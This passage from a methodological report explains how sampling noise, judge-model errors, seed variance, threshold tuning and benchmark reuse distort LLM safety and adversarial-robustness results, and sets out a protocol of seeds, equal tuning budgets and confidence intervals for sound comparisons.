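The average failure rate is much steadier than these figures suggest, because lucky and unlucky replies partly cancel out. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts and found that 7.50% of replies were harmful with five replies per prompt and 7.54% with 150.

With fewer prompts, less of the noise cancels. Miller splits the variance of an average score over n prompts, with K replies to each, into two parts:

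$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{V_{\text{replies}}}{K}\right)$$

Sampling more replies per prompt reduces only the variance due to randomness in the replies, not the variance due to the choice of prompts. If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the prompts, four replies per prompt halve the total variance compared with one reply, and no number of replies can remove more than two thirds of it. If the model almost always refuses some prompts and almost always answers the others, extra replies help less and researchers need more prompts.

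Testing at temperature 0 makes results more repeatable. In Larsen's test of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, a single reply matched the majority label for that temperature on 98.7% of prompts, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. But Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being measured. If a model gives harmful help in 30% of its replies to a prompt at normal settings, a test at temperature 0 may record a refusal every time.

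Raising the temperature can move average safety in either direction. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from about 94.6% at temperature 0 to 92.4% at temperature 1. In Larsen's test, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

### Rare failures

If a model fails with probability p on each independent reply to a prompt, the chance of at least one failure in N replies is

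$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If a problem appears in 1% of replies, a single reply misses it 99 times out of 100, but 100 replies reveal it at least once 63% of the time. A few clean runs are therefore weak evidence of safety. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, runs each task four times and cautions that zero failures in four runs do not establish safety. An agent that fails half the time would still pass all four runs one time in 16.

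In Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment, going from 5 to 150 replies hardly changed the average failure rate but doubled the number of prompts with at least one failure, from 771 to 1,554. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,000 replies at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful prompts. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one reply that the judge marked as harmful.

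| Model | One reply at temperature 0 | 10,000 replies at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can depend on the number of replies sampled per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B at first failed on fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 replies per prompt it had failed on more.

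Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, 63% of prompts will have at least one false alarm after 10,000 replies each, even if the model never fails. The false-alarm rate for Olmo-3-7B was evidently lower, since only 17.9% of its prompts had any flagged reply, but it could be higher for other models.

The average failure rate measures how often a reply is harmful. The share of prompts that produce at least one harmful reply matters more when someone keeps asking, but two defences can be compared on that share only if both are tested with the same number of replies per prompt.

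### The judge's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes distort a reported rate. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Then, on average,

$$\text{reported rate} = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{s-f}$$

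*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that take audio input, compared its judge with human labels on 500 replies. The judge flagged 183 of 186 unsafe replies (s = 98.4%) but also 43 of 314 safe ones (f = 13.7%). With this judge, true failure rates of 10% and 5% would appear as 22.2% and 17.9%. The gap would shrink from 5 points to 4.2, while its standard error on 100 unpaired prompts would grow from 3.7 points to 5.7.

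*SARSteer* argues that because nearly all the judge's errors are false alarms, the defence's true benefit is, if anything, larger than reported. This holds only if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defence, which the published table doesn't show because it pools the two conditions. Suppose a defence leaves the true failure rate at 10% but changes the style of the safe replies, so that the false-alarm rate f on those replies falls from 13.7% to 8.7%. The defence would appear to lower the failure rate by 4.5 points.

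In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of replies could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 points. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.3 million replies and found that their failure rates differed by up to 24 points for some models.

Such errors can make a gap between two models look far more certain than it is. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful prompts. According to the automated judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% and Claude to 78.9%, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). With human labels, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge's figures are estimated from a chart, and the test does not account for both models answering the same prompts,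 but most of the gap clearly came from the judge. The original paper also used larger internal tests, and Beyer and colleagues consider its overall findings sound.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for judges. On replies labelled by people, four judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. But another judge had already flagged all 6,642 of these replies as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, so the judges would be much more accurate on a full set of replies. The study is better evidence that a judge's flag alone is weak evidence of harm. On one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

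Using several judges helps only partly. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports results from several judges because they agreed only moderately, so readers can see how much a result depends on the judge. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. Judges may also share weaknesses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they were poor at spotting unsafe advice in fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit violence.

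Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. This would expose a judge that fails badly, but not one with a small bias. With 100 safe replies and a false-alarm rate of 13.7%, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Correcting the score with so few labels also has limits, because *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that corrected scores and their intervals can become unstable.

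### The seed of the training run

If a defence retrains the model, its results also vary with the random seed. The closest measurements come from ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set). Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two general-purpose data sets, with five seeds each, and tested them on 440 harmful prompts. In the most extreme case, the failure rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

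The highest and lowest of five runs are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart, so this range suggests a standard deviation across seeds of about 4 points. That is some 20 times what is typical for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The usual spread is probably smaller, because this was the widest range among many combinations and random sampling of replies added to it. Safety training may also behave differently from fine-tuning that weakens safety as a side effect.

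Seed-to-seed spreads from other language tasks can't replace repeated runs of the defence itself, because they vary too much between tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks unrelated to safety. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 to 18.2 points, depending on the task.

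### Thresholds and instructions tuned on the benchmark

A guard model gives each text a harm score and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found that two fine-tuned guard models had their best F1, a score that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, with a threshold near 0.1 rather than the usual 0.5. A paper that tunes the threshold of its own guard model but leaves the models it is compared with at 0.5 could therefore report a gain that comes only from tuning.

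*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the guard model catches all of those examples by construction. The resulting error on new examples of the same kind is small. With n known examples, a new one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring below all of them, which is about 1% for n = 100.

Choosing an instruction on a small benchmark can inflate a result much more than choosing a checkpoint on a large one. Suppose researchers try 20 wordings of a safety instruction on the same 100 prompts. All have a true failure rate of 10%, and any two give different results on 8 prompts (an invented figure). The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √8, or 2.8 points, which corresponds to 2.8/√2 = 2.0 points for each wording. By the best-of-k formula, the luckiest wording would score about 1.87 × 2.0 = 3.7 points better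 than average, so its failure rate would appear to be about 6% instead of 10%. The same calculation for 20 checkpoints on 10,000 images gave only 0.26 points.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones. Chance can't explain a drop of 57 points. The model may have been trained on the public prompts or fitted too closely to their style, but the new prompts were also harder because they hid the harmful request in a context. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

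### What researchers and developers disclose

Few papers give readers enough information to judge these uncertainties. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from 2018 to 2024, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Beyer and colleagues found that safety evaluations rarely report uncertainty, and named OpenAI's paper on o1 as one of the few exceptions.

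Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama 3 models gave confidence intervals for many tests, but Miller showed that some were probably too narrow because they were calculated as if related questions were independent. On one reading test with several questions per passage, correcting for this tripled the standard error. Safety benchmarks that include several rewordings of the same request need the same correction.

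## Fresh test sets: does long use of the same benchmark inflate scores?

Researchers have used the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for well over a decade. Croce and colleagues put the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 3,000. Even a researcher who tunes only on a validation set builds on methods that others kept because they scored well on the test images. Choosing one checkpoint on the test set adds only about 0.2 points, but thousands of such choices could add up. Part of the field's progress might therefore not carry over to new photographs.

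### How repeated scoring can inflate a result

If 1,000 programs guess every label at random on a test of 10,000 images in two classes, their scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the luckiest gets about 51.6%. A majority vote among the roughly 500 programs that scored above 50% gets about 57%, because each is right slightly more often than chance on these particular images and the vote adds up these small advantages. On new images, the same vote gets only 50%.

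A test set is reused adaptively when its earlier scores influence which model is submitted next. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) used this kind of reuse to attack competition leaderboards. They submitted random labels, then took a majority vote of the submissions that scored above chance. With k submissions and n test examples, the vote's score inflation grows roughly as √(k/n), much faster than the inflation from reporting the best of k random submissions.

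Reusing a held-out set can inflate scores even when nobody intends to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 input variables that were pure noise. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out data, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

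Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. An algorithm compares a model's scores on the training and held-out sets. It returns only the training score unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case it returns the held-out score with random noise added. This prevented the false result in the simulation, but the threshold was 4 points, so a reported score could be off by that much. That is too large an error for comparing defences that differ by one or two points.

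Blum and Hardt's Ladder is designed for leaderboards. It shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Small lucky fluctuations therefore give the participant nothing to build on. The worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions:

$$\text{error} \lesssim \left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

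One version of the method sets its own margin by requiring a new model to win by one standard error of the paired difference, which is about 0.32 percentage points if two models disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 images. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that still causes severe overfitting under this method when the test set is small.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why reusing a test set often does little harm. Researchers who only check whether a new model scores well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. This is less reassuring about claimed gains of a few tenths of a point.

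### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The direct way to test whether long use has inflated scores is to collect new images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues drew 2,000 new images, known as CIFAR-10.1, from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They followed the original selection procedure as closely as they could and even matched the mix of subjects within each class, such as the share of stealth bombers among the aeroplanes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they added a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images and tested more models.

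Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a straight line described the relation well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{original accuracy} - 72.7\%$$

Each point gained on the old test images corresponded to 1.69 points on the new ones. If tuning to the old images had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after more years of tuning, and gains would have been smaller on the new images than on the old.

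A slope above 1 may sound as if newer models cope better with new images, but uniformly harder images would also produce it, because a model at 98% has few borderline images to lose. Recht and colleagues (2019) offer a simple model of this. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images has mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

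Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below z. If every image becomes harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls equally for every classifier. The last column applies this check to the published CIFAR-10 scores.

| Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points | Drop in Φ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
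| Shake-Shake with cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 0.42 |
| WRN-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The drop is almost the same for the best network as for a much older kind of method, as we would expect if the new images were harder. On ImageNet it rises slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet (2012) to 0.36 for the model with the best original score. This increase amounts to about 1.5 points for the best model, and could come from mild tuning on the original test set or from new images that vary more in difficulty.

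A further experiment showed that the choice of images can easily produce such drops. Recht and colleagues asked online workers whether each candidate ImageNet photograph showed the object named in its label. They then built three test sets, all with correct labels, that differed in how many workers had to agree. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 percentage points.

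They acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated all the scores by a similar amount. That would overstate how good the models are but cancel out in comparisons between them. In the 2018 study, retuning the usual hyperparameters recovered only about 0.6 points of the 8-point drop. That is a small part of the drop, but it is not small compared with the gains that many robustness papers report.

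### Thousands of submissions on Kaggle

New images can differ from the old ones in difficulty, which makes the effect of tuning hard to isolate. Kaggle competitions avoid this problem because the platform usually splits each test set at random, shows participants their scores on one part during the contest, and ranks them on the other part at the end.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference was usually within 2 percentage points and was about as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but four of them had very little independent test data and the fifth had not split its data at random. The most popular competition drew 35,247 submissions without a large overfitting effect.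 Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. CIFAR-10's test set has exactly that many, but some robustness papers attack only 1,000 images.

The top tenth of submissions showed more signs of overfitting. In one contest, their public scores were about a point too high. Individual teams can also mislead themselves. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a particle-physics contest that adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth.

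One reason for the small effects is that competing models make similar mistakes. As with neighbouring checkpoints, testing a thousand similar models gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are highly similar and that, both in theory and in experiments, this allows a test set to be reused more times before scores become inflated.

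This protection may be weaker for robust accuracy. If two networks each have 96% clean accuracy, one can be right where the other is wrong on at most 8% of the images. At 50% robust accuracy, that limit rises to 100%. Lee and Chung's best and last checkpoints differed on 13.5% of the images under attack, although they came from the same training run.

### Robust accuracy on new images

Croce and colleagues used AutoAttack to test robust models on CIFAR-10.1 and on CINIC-10, which contains shrunken ImageNet photographs. They found a clear positive correlation between robust accuracy on these datasets and robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

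Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, made the largest comparison, with 706 models. For CIFAR-10, they used four other image collections, including CIFAR-10.1, and 15 kinds of corruption such as blur, fog and noise. They replaced AutoAttack with the faster MM5 attack, whose results differed by only 0.16 points on average. For most of these changes in the images, a linear fit based on robust accuracy on the original test set explained over 90% of the variation between models. Broad progress in robustness therefore carries over to new images.

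In their main CIFAR-10 table, however, the most robust model's lead over the least robust shrinks from 27.4 points on the original images to an average of 19.1 across the changed ones. Recht and colleagues would expect tuning to produce diminishing returns like these, though they found none for clean accuracy. But corrupted images make up half the weight of the average, and a defence against tiny perturbations may not help much against corruptions such as fog. The corrupted images are also altered copies of the original test images, so some of the effect of any tuning to the originals would carry over. The smaller lead therefore neither proves nor rules out tuning.

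A strong correlation across hundreds of models can also leave large errors for individual models. If scores on new images have a standard deviation of 5 points across models, predictions from a line that explains 90% of the variance are still typically off by 5 × √0.1, or about 1.6 points. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker models, the correlation weakened considerably for several image changes, including fog and noise.

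### How often close models change places

The published scores also show how the size of the gap between two models affects the chance that their order holds. The table counts the pairs whose order reversed. The first row covers the 24 networks in the 2018 study with more than 90% clean accuracy on the original images. The other rows cover the CIFAR-10 models in Li and colleagues' two main tables, using the average over new and corrupted images.

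| Measure | Reversed, originally less than 1 point apart | Reversed, originally 1 point or more apart |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 | 23 of 101 pairs | 0 of 175 pairs |
| Robust accuracy, limit on each colour value | 4 of 15 | 8 of 175 |
| Robust accuracy, limit on the total size of the change | 3 of 10 | 0 of 161 |

In each row, roughly a quarter of the close pairs changed places, compared with very few of the others. If the new order were random, about half would have changed places. A lead of less than a point is therefore only weak evidence that a model is better. Larger leads can also disappear, as in the second row, where the models ranked third to seventh span 1.7 points on the original images but fall within 0.4 points of each other on the changed images, in a different order.

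These reversals don't prove that the original leads came from tuning, because the new scores are noisy too. If two defences disagree on 10% of the images, a one-point lead is about three standard errors on the original test set but only 1.4 on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1. The new set is large enough to confirm a five-point lead but not a half-point lead.

Selecting the best result across a whole field could easily inflate the top score by half a point. If 1,000 equally good methods each reported a single run, and the typical spread between seeds was 0.2 points, the highest score would be about 0.65 points above the average by luck. That difference would barely show in a plot that covers 27 points of progress.

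A larger set of new images could test such small leads. CIFAR-10.2, another replication from the same source, contains 12,000 images. Li and colleagues used only the 2,000 set aside for testing, but the other 10,000 are also absent from the training data of a network trained on the original CIFAR-10. With all 12,000, a one-point difference between the same two defences would be about 3.5 standard errors.

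## What a sound comparison requires, and what it costs

To find out whether a new activation function or training method will help people who train with new seeds and use new images, researchers have to keep their own choices away from the images that decide the result. For a typical case, such as a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, they can do so in seven steps:

1. State the claim and the smallest gain that would matter.
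2. Split validation images off from the training set.
3. Give every method, old or new, the same tuning budget.
4. Fix the settings and the rule for choosing the checkpoint.
5. Retrain every method with fresh seeds.
6. Attack the final networks on the test images once.
7. Report every run, the mean difference and its confidence interval.

### The smallest gain that matters and the number of seeds

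The claim "this function improves robustness" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that replacing ReLU with softplus, with settings chosen on validation images, raises the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack by at least half a percentage point, on average over seeds. The half-point threshold is a judgement. Switching activation functions takes almost no extra work or computation, so a small gain may be worth having, but a method that doubles the training time should achieve more.

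The smallest gain that matters, Δ, and the seed spread, s, determine how many runs each method needs:

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the methods are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size Δ. The factor of 2 accounts for noise in both averages. To detect a gain of 0.5 points, each method needs 4 seeds if the spread is 0.25 points and 16 if it is 0.5.

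The formula assumes that the spread is known, but researchers estimate it from the same few runs. They therefore have to use a t-test, which requires a larger difference for significance when there are few runs. The table shows how many seeds this adds. The last column uses the 28 hours per run on one graphics card (28 GPU-hours) that Yu and colleagues (2025) reported for RCR-AF.

| Gain to detect | Seeds per method, formula | Seeds per method, t-test | GPU-hours for two methods, t-test |
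|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × seed spread | 1 | 3 | 168 |
| 2 × seed spread | 4 | 6 | 336 |
| 1 × seed spread | 16 | 17 | 952 |
| 0.5 × seed spread | 64 | 64 | 3,584 |

A few pilot runs give a poor estimate of the spread. After three runs, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. It is safer to plan with one of the larger published spreads for a similar set-up, such as 0.4 points for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

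In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, scores can vary so much between seeds that small gains are almost impossible to confirm. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, so confirming a 2-point gain takes about 99 seeds per method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs that differed only in their seeds, split into two groups of five. A t-test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). The test used scores from all of training, and scores from the same run are not independent, which probably made the difference look more certain than it was. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn more generally that a test's error rates can be wrong when the data violate its assumptions.

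### Enough validation images

With 1,000 validation images, the standard error of accuracy is about 1.6 points, which is larger than the difference between most reasonable settings, so researchers should compare settings image by image. If two settings disagree on 10% of the images, the standard error of their difference is √100 = 10 images, or 1 point. With 5,000 validation images, the standard error falls to √500 = 22 images, or 0.45 points. So 1,000 images are enough to rule out a weight decay that lowers accuracy by five points, but not to choose between two good values of a shape parameter.

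Holding out 5,000 images leaves 45,000 for training while the researchers tune. The final networks can train on all 50,000, since they have to be trained from scratch anyway. That leaves no images for choosing a checkpoint, so the researchers have to fix the number of epochs during tuning. Or they can hold out 1,000 images in every final run and use those to choose each checkpoint, which leaves every method with slightly less training data.

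If the best two settings are still too close to separate, the researchers can train both with a second seed or follow a rule they set in advance, such as keeping the setting nearer the default. A wrong choice between them sacrifices little performance and can't inflate the test score.

### The same tuning budget for every method

The winner of a comparison can depend on how many settings the researchers try. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report a curve of the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried. Researchers can calculate it from a random search they have already run, without training any more networks. If F(v) is the share of scores at or below v, and F(v⁻) the share strictly below it, the expected best of n tries is

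$$\sum_v v\,\big[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\big]$$

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this estimate tends to be too low and derived an unbiased alternative. The original formula draws settings with replacement, so the same setting can count twice. The alternative removes the bias by averaging the best score over all groups of n different settings.

Suppose a random search gives validation scores of 49.6, 49.8, 50.0, 50.2 and 50.4% for the old function, and 46, 48, 49, 51 and 52% for the new one.

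| Settings tried | Expected best, old function | Expected best, new function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 50.2% | 50.7% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 50.4% | 52.0% |

These values are unbiased. For the new function with two tries, the original formula would give 50.4% instead of 50.7%. Someone who can run only one try should use the old function, but someone who can tune should use the new one. Testing five settings of the new function against one of the old would produce a reported gain of about 2.0 points, when equal tuning gives 1.6.

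Dodge and colleagues found a real case of this when they classified sentences from film reviews with logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and a small neural network, trying 50 random settings for each. They estimated that logistic regression would do better with fewer than ten tries, and the neural network with more.

They also estimated how much tuning had gone into the published results of four models on a test of textual reasoning. Matching the published score took about 2 tries for the simplest baseline and 20 for the paper's new model. With many tries each, all four models improved substantially on their published scores, and the three neural models performed similarly.

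Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that giving each method the same number of tries doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Researchers have used ReLU for years and know roughly which settings suit it, so eight tries are more likely to find good settings for ReLU than for a new activation function. If one method takes much longer to train than another, it may also be fairer to give them equal computing time instead.

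### How the search range can reverse a result

The choice of which settings to search, and over what range, can also change the conclusion. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. They repeated a well-known comparison of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, using a VGG16 network and CIFAR-10. When they tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD was more accurate. When they also tuned Adam's ε parameter, the two performed about equally well.

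The reason probably lies in Adam's formula. At each step, it changes a weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate, m a running average of the gradients and v a running average of their squares. The default ε is tiny, but Adam did best when it was enormous, and Cooper and colleagues settled on a range from 10¹⁰ to 10¹². At such values √v hardly matters, so Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum (SGD that follows a running average of the gradients). The wider search therefore let Adam imitate its rival. Whether the result still counts as Adam depends on the claim, which is another reason to state the claim first.

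Significance tests would not have revealed the problem. In the first experiment, the difference was statistically significant, but only for that search range. More seeds would have made the researchers more confident in a conclusion that a wider search overturns.

Cooper and colleagues suggest widening the search range until performance starts to fall, and checking whether the conclusion survives different random draws of settings. They ran 200 trials per optimiser, repeatedly drew small samples of the results and took a majority verdict each time. SGD came out ahead in 21% of the draws. They could therefore conclude that SGD was not better than Adam if they required 75% of draws to agree, but could draw no conclusion if they required 80%. They prove that a stricter version of this procedure prevents contradictory conclusions, but only if the possible search ranges don't differ too much.

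A simpler precaution is to extend the search range whenever the best setting lies at its edge, and to give the other methods the same number of extra trials. This would have helped with CROWN-IBP and SABR in certified training, where their best settings lay outside an earlier benchmark's search range.

### Fresh seeds, and what else to vary

Once the settings are fixed, the researchers retrain each method with seeds they did not use for tuning, so that a setting that scored best in tuning because of a lucky seed loses that advantage.

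Bouthillier and colleagues studied what else researchers should vary. Their five tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 images, marking objects in photographs, two language tasks, and predicting how strongly short protein fragments bind to immune molecules. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 networks and held everything else fixed.

| Source of variation | Size |
|---|---|
| Which examples are used for training and testing | the largest |
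| Initial weights | generally less than half the variance from the choice of examples |
| Order of the training data | similar to initial weights |
| Randomness in the hyperparameter search | on average similar to initial weights |

Most papers that report several seeds change only the initial weights or the data order, and so leave out the largest source. Averaging can't make up for this. If every run uses the same split of the data, any peculiarity of that split affects all of them. If the scores of k runs have variance V and an average correlation of ρ because of what they share, the variance of their mean is

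$$\frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

Only the first term shrinks as researchers add runs. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and ρ = 0.5, the mean of ten runs still has a standard error of 0.37 points. If varying more things at once reduces ρ to 0.1, the standard error falls to 0.22 points for the same amount of compute.

The most thorough method repeats the hyperparameter search for every run. For 100 runs, this took Bouthillier and colleagues 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours when they searched once and reused the settings. When they reused the settings and varied only the initial weights, 100 runs were no more precise than two runs with separate searches. Varying only the data split made 100 runs as precise as 2 to 10 runs with separate searches, and varying everything except the search made them as precise as 2 to 100, depending on the task.

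Robustness researchers can't follow this advice completely, because redrawing the CIFAR-10 test set would prevent them from comparing their results with published scores. They can keep the official test set and still vary the initial weights, data order, image augmentation and validation split between runs. They then need to account separately for the chance effect of which images are in the test set.

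Using the test set once means not changing the method or its settings in response to a test result. If researchers find a bug after seeing the test result, they have to fix it, but they should also report the first result.

### Intervals across seeds and across images

Suppose the final runs give these robust accuracies.

| | Five runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 49.8, 50.1, 50.3, 50.0, 49.8% | 50.0% | 0.21 |
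| New function | 50.7, 50.4, 50.9, 50.3, 50.7% | 50.6% | 0.24 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the means is

$$(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A) \pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n}+\frac{s_B^2}{n}}$$

where t is about 2.31 for five runs per method. The result is 0.60 ± 0.33, or 0.27 to 0.93 points. The new function is better on these test images, but the gain could still be smaller than the half point that the researchers said would matter. This interval corresponds to Welch's t-test, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) includes in a short list of methods sufficient for most experimental papers.

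Bouthillier and colleagues recommend training both methods with the same list of seeds and analysing the differences pair by pair. This helps when paired runs share something that affects both scores, such as the data split. If the methods use different activation functions and the split is fixed, the paired scores may hardly be correlated, because training amplifies small differences. Pairing then makes the test slightly weaker, since the critical t value rises from 2.31 to 2.78 with five pairs.

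The bootstrap, another way to get an interval, resamples the results many times with replacement and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated averages. It needs many more than five seeds. In simulations for *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 90.0% of the time with 50 seeds and 93.3% with 200.

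The bootstrap works well for test images because there are 10,000 of them. For each image, the researchers take the share of new networks that classify it correctly and subtract the share of ReLU networks that do. They then draw 10,000 images with replacement, average their differences, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 across images, the average has a standard error of 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002, or 0.2 points, and the interval is about 0.2 to 1.0 points.

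With only one network per method, the paired count from the start of the report is enough. If only the new network classifies 340 images correctly and only the old network classifies another 280 correctly, the difference is 60/√(340 + 280) = 2.4 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. This result applies only to those two networks.

To account for both new seeds and new images, researchers can combine the two standard errors into one, √(0.145² + 0.2²) = 0.25 points, which gives an interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points. This interval is slightly too wide because both standard errors include some of the same noise.

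Bouthillier and colleagues instead prefer to measure the probability that one run of the new method beats one run of the old. They recommend accepting an improvement only if this probability is clearly above 50% and could plausibly exceed 75%. If scores are normally distributed, 75% corresponds to a gain of about one seed spread. They calculate that each method needs 29 runs to limit both false alarms and missed improvements to 5%. In their simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and gave false alarms about 10% of the time. With 50 runs, their criterion missed about 30% and gave false alarms about 5% of the time.

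### Correcting for several comparisons

If a researcher tests m independent claims at the 5% level and none is true, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^m$$

If each claim is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% for three independent claims and 64% for twenty. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of claims. A researcher who compares three new functions with ReLU would require p < 0.0167 for each. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the factor of 16 in the sample-size formula rises to about 21.

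Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real gains. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.200, Bonferroni accepts one claim and Holm accepts two.

Neither correction helps if the researcher leaves some comparisons out of the paper. Both also become very strict when there are many methods. Bouthillier and colleagues note that in a competition with hundreds of entrants, the choice of winner is always partly arbitrary.

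| Tool | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
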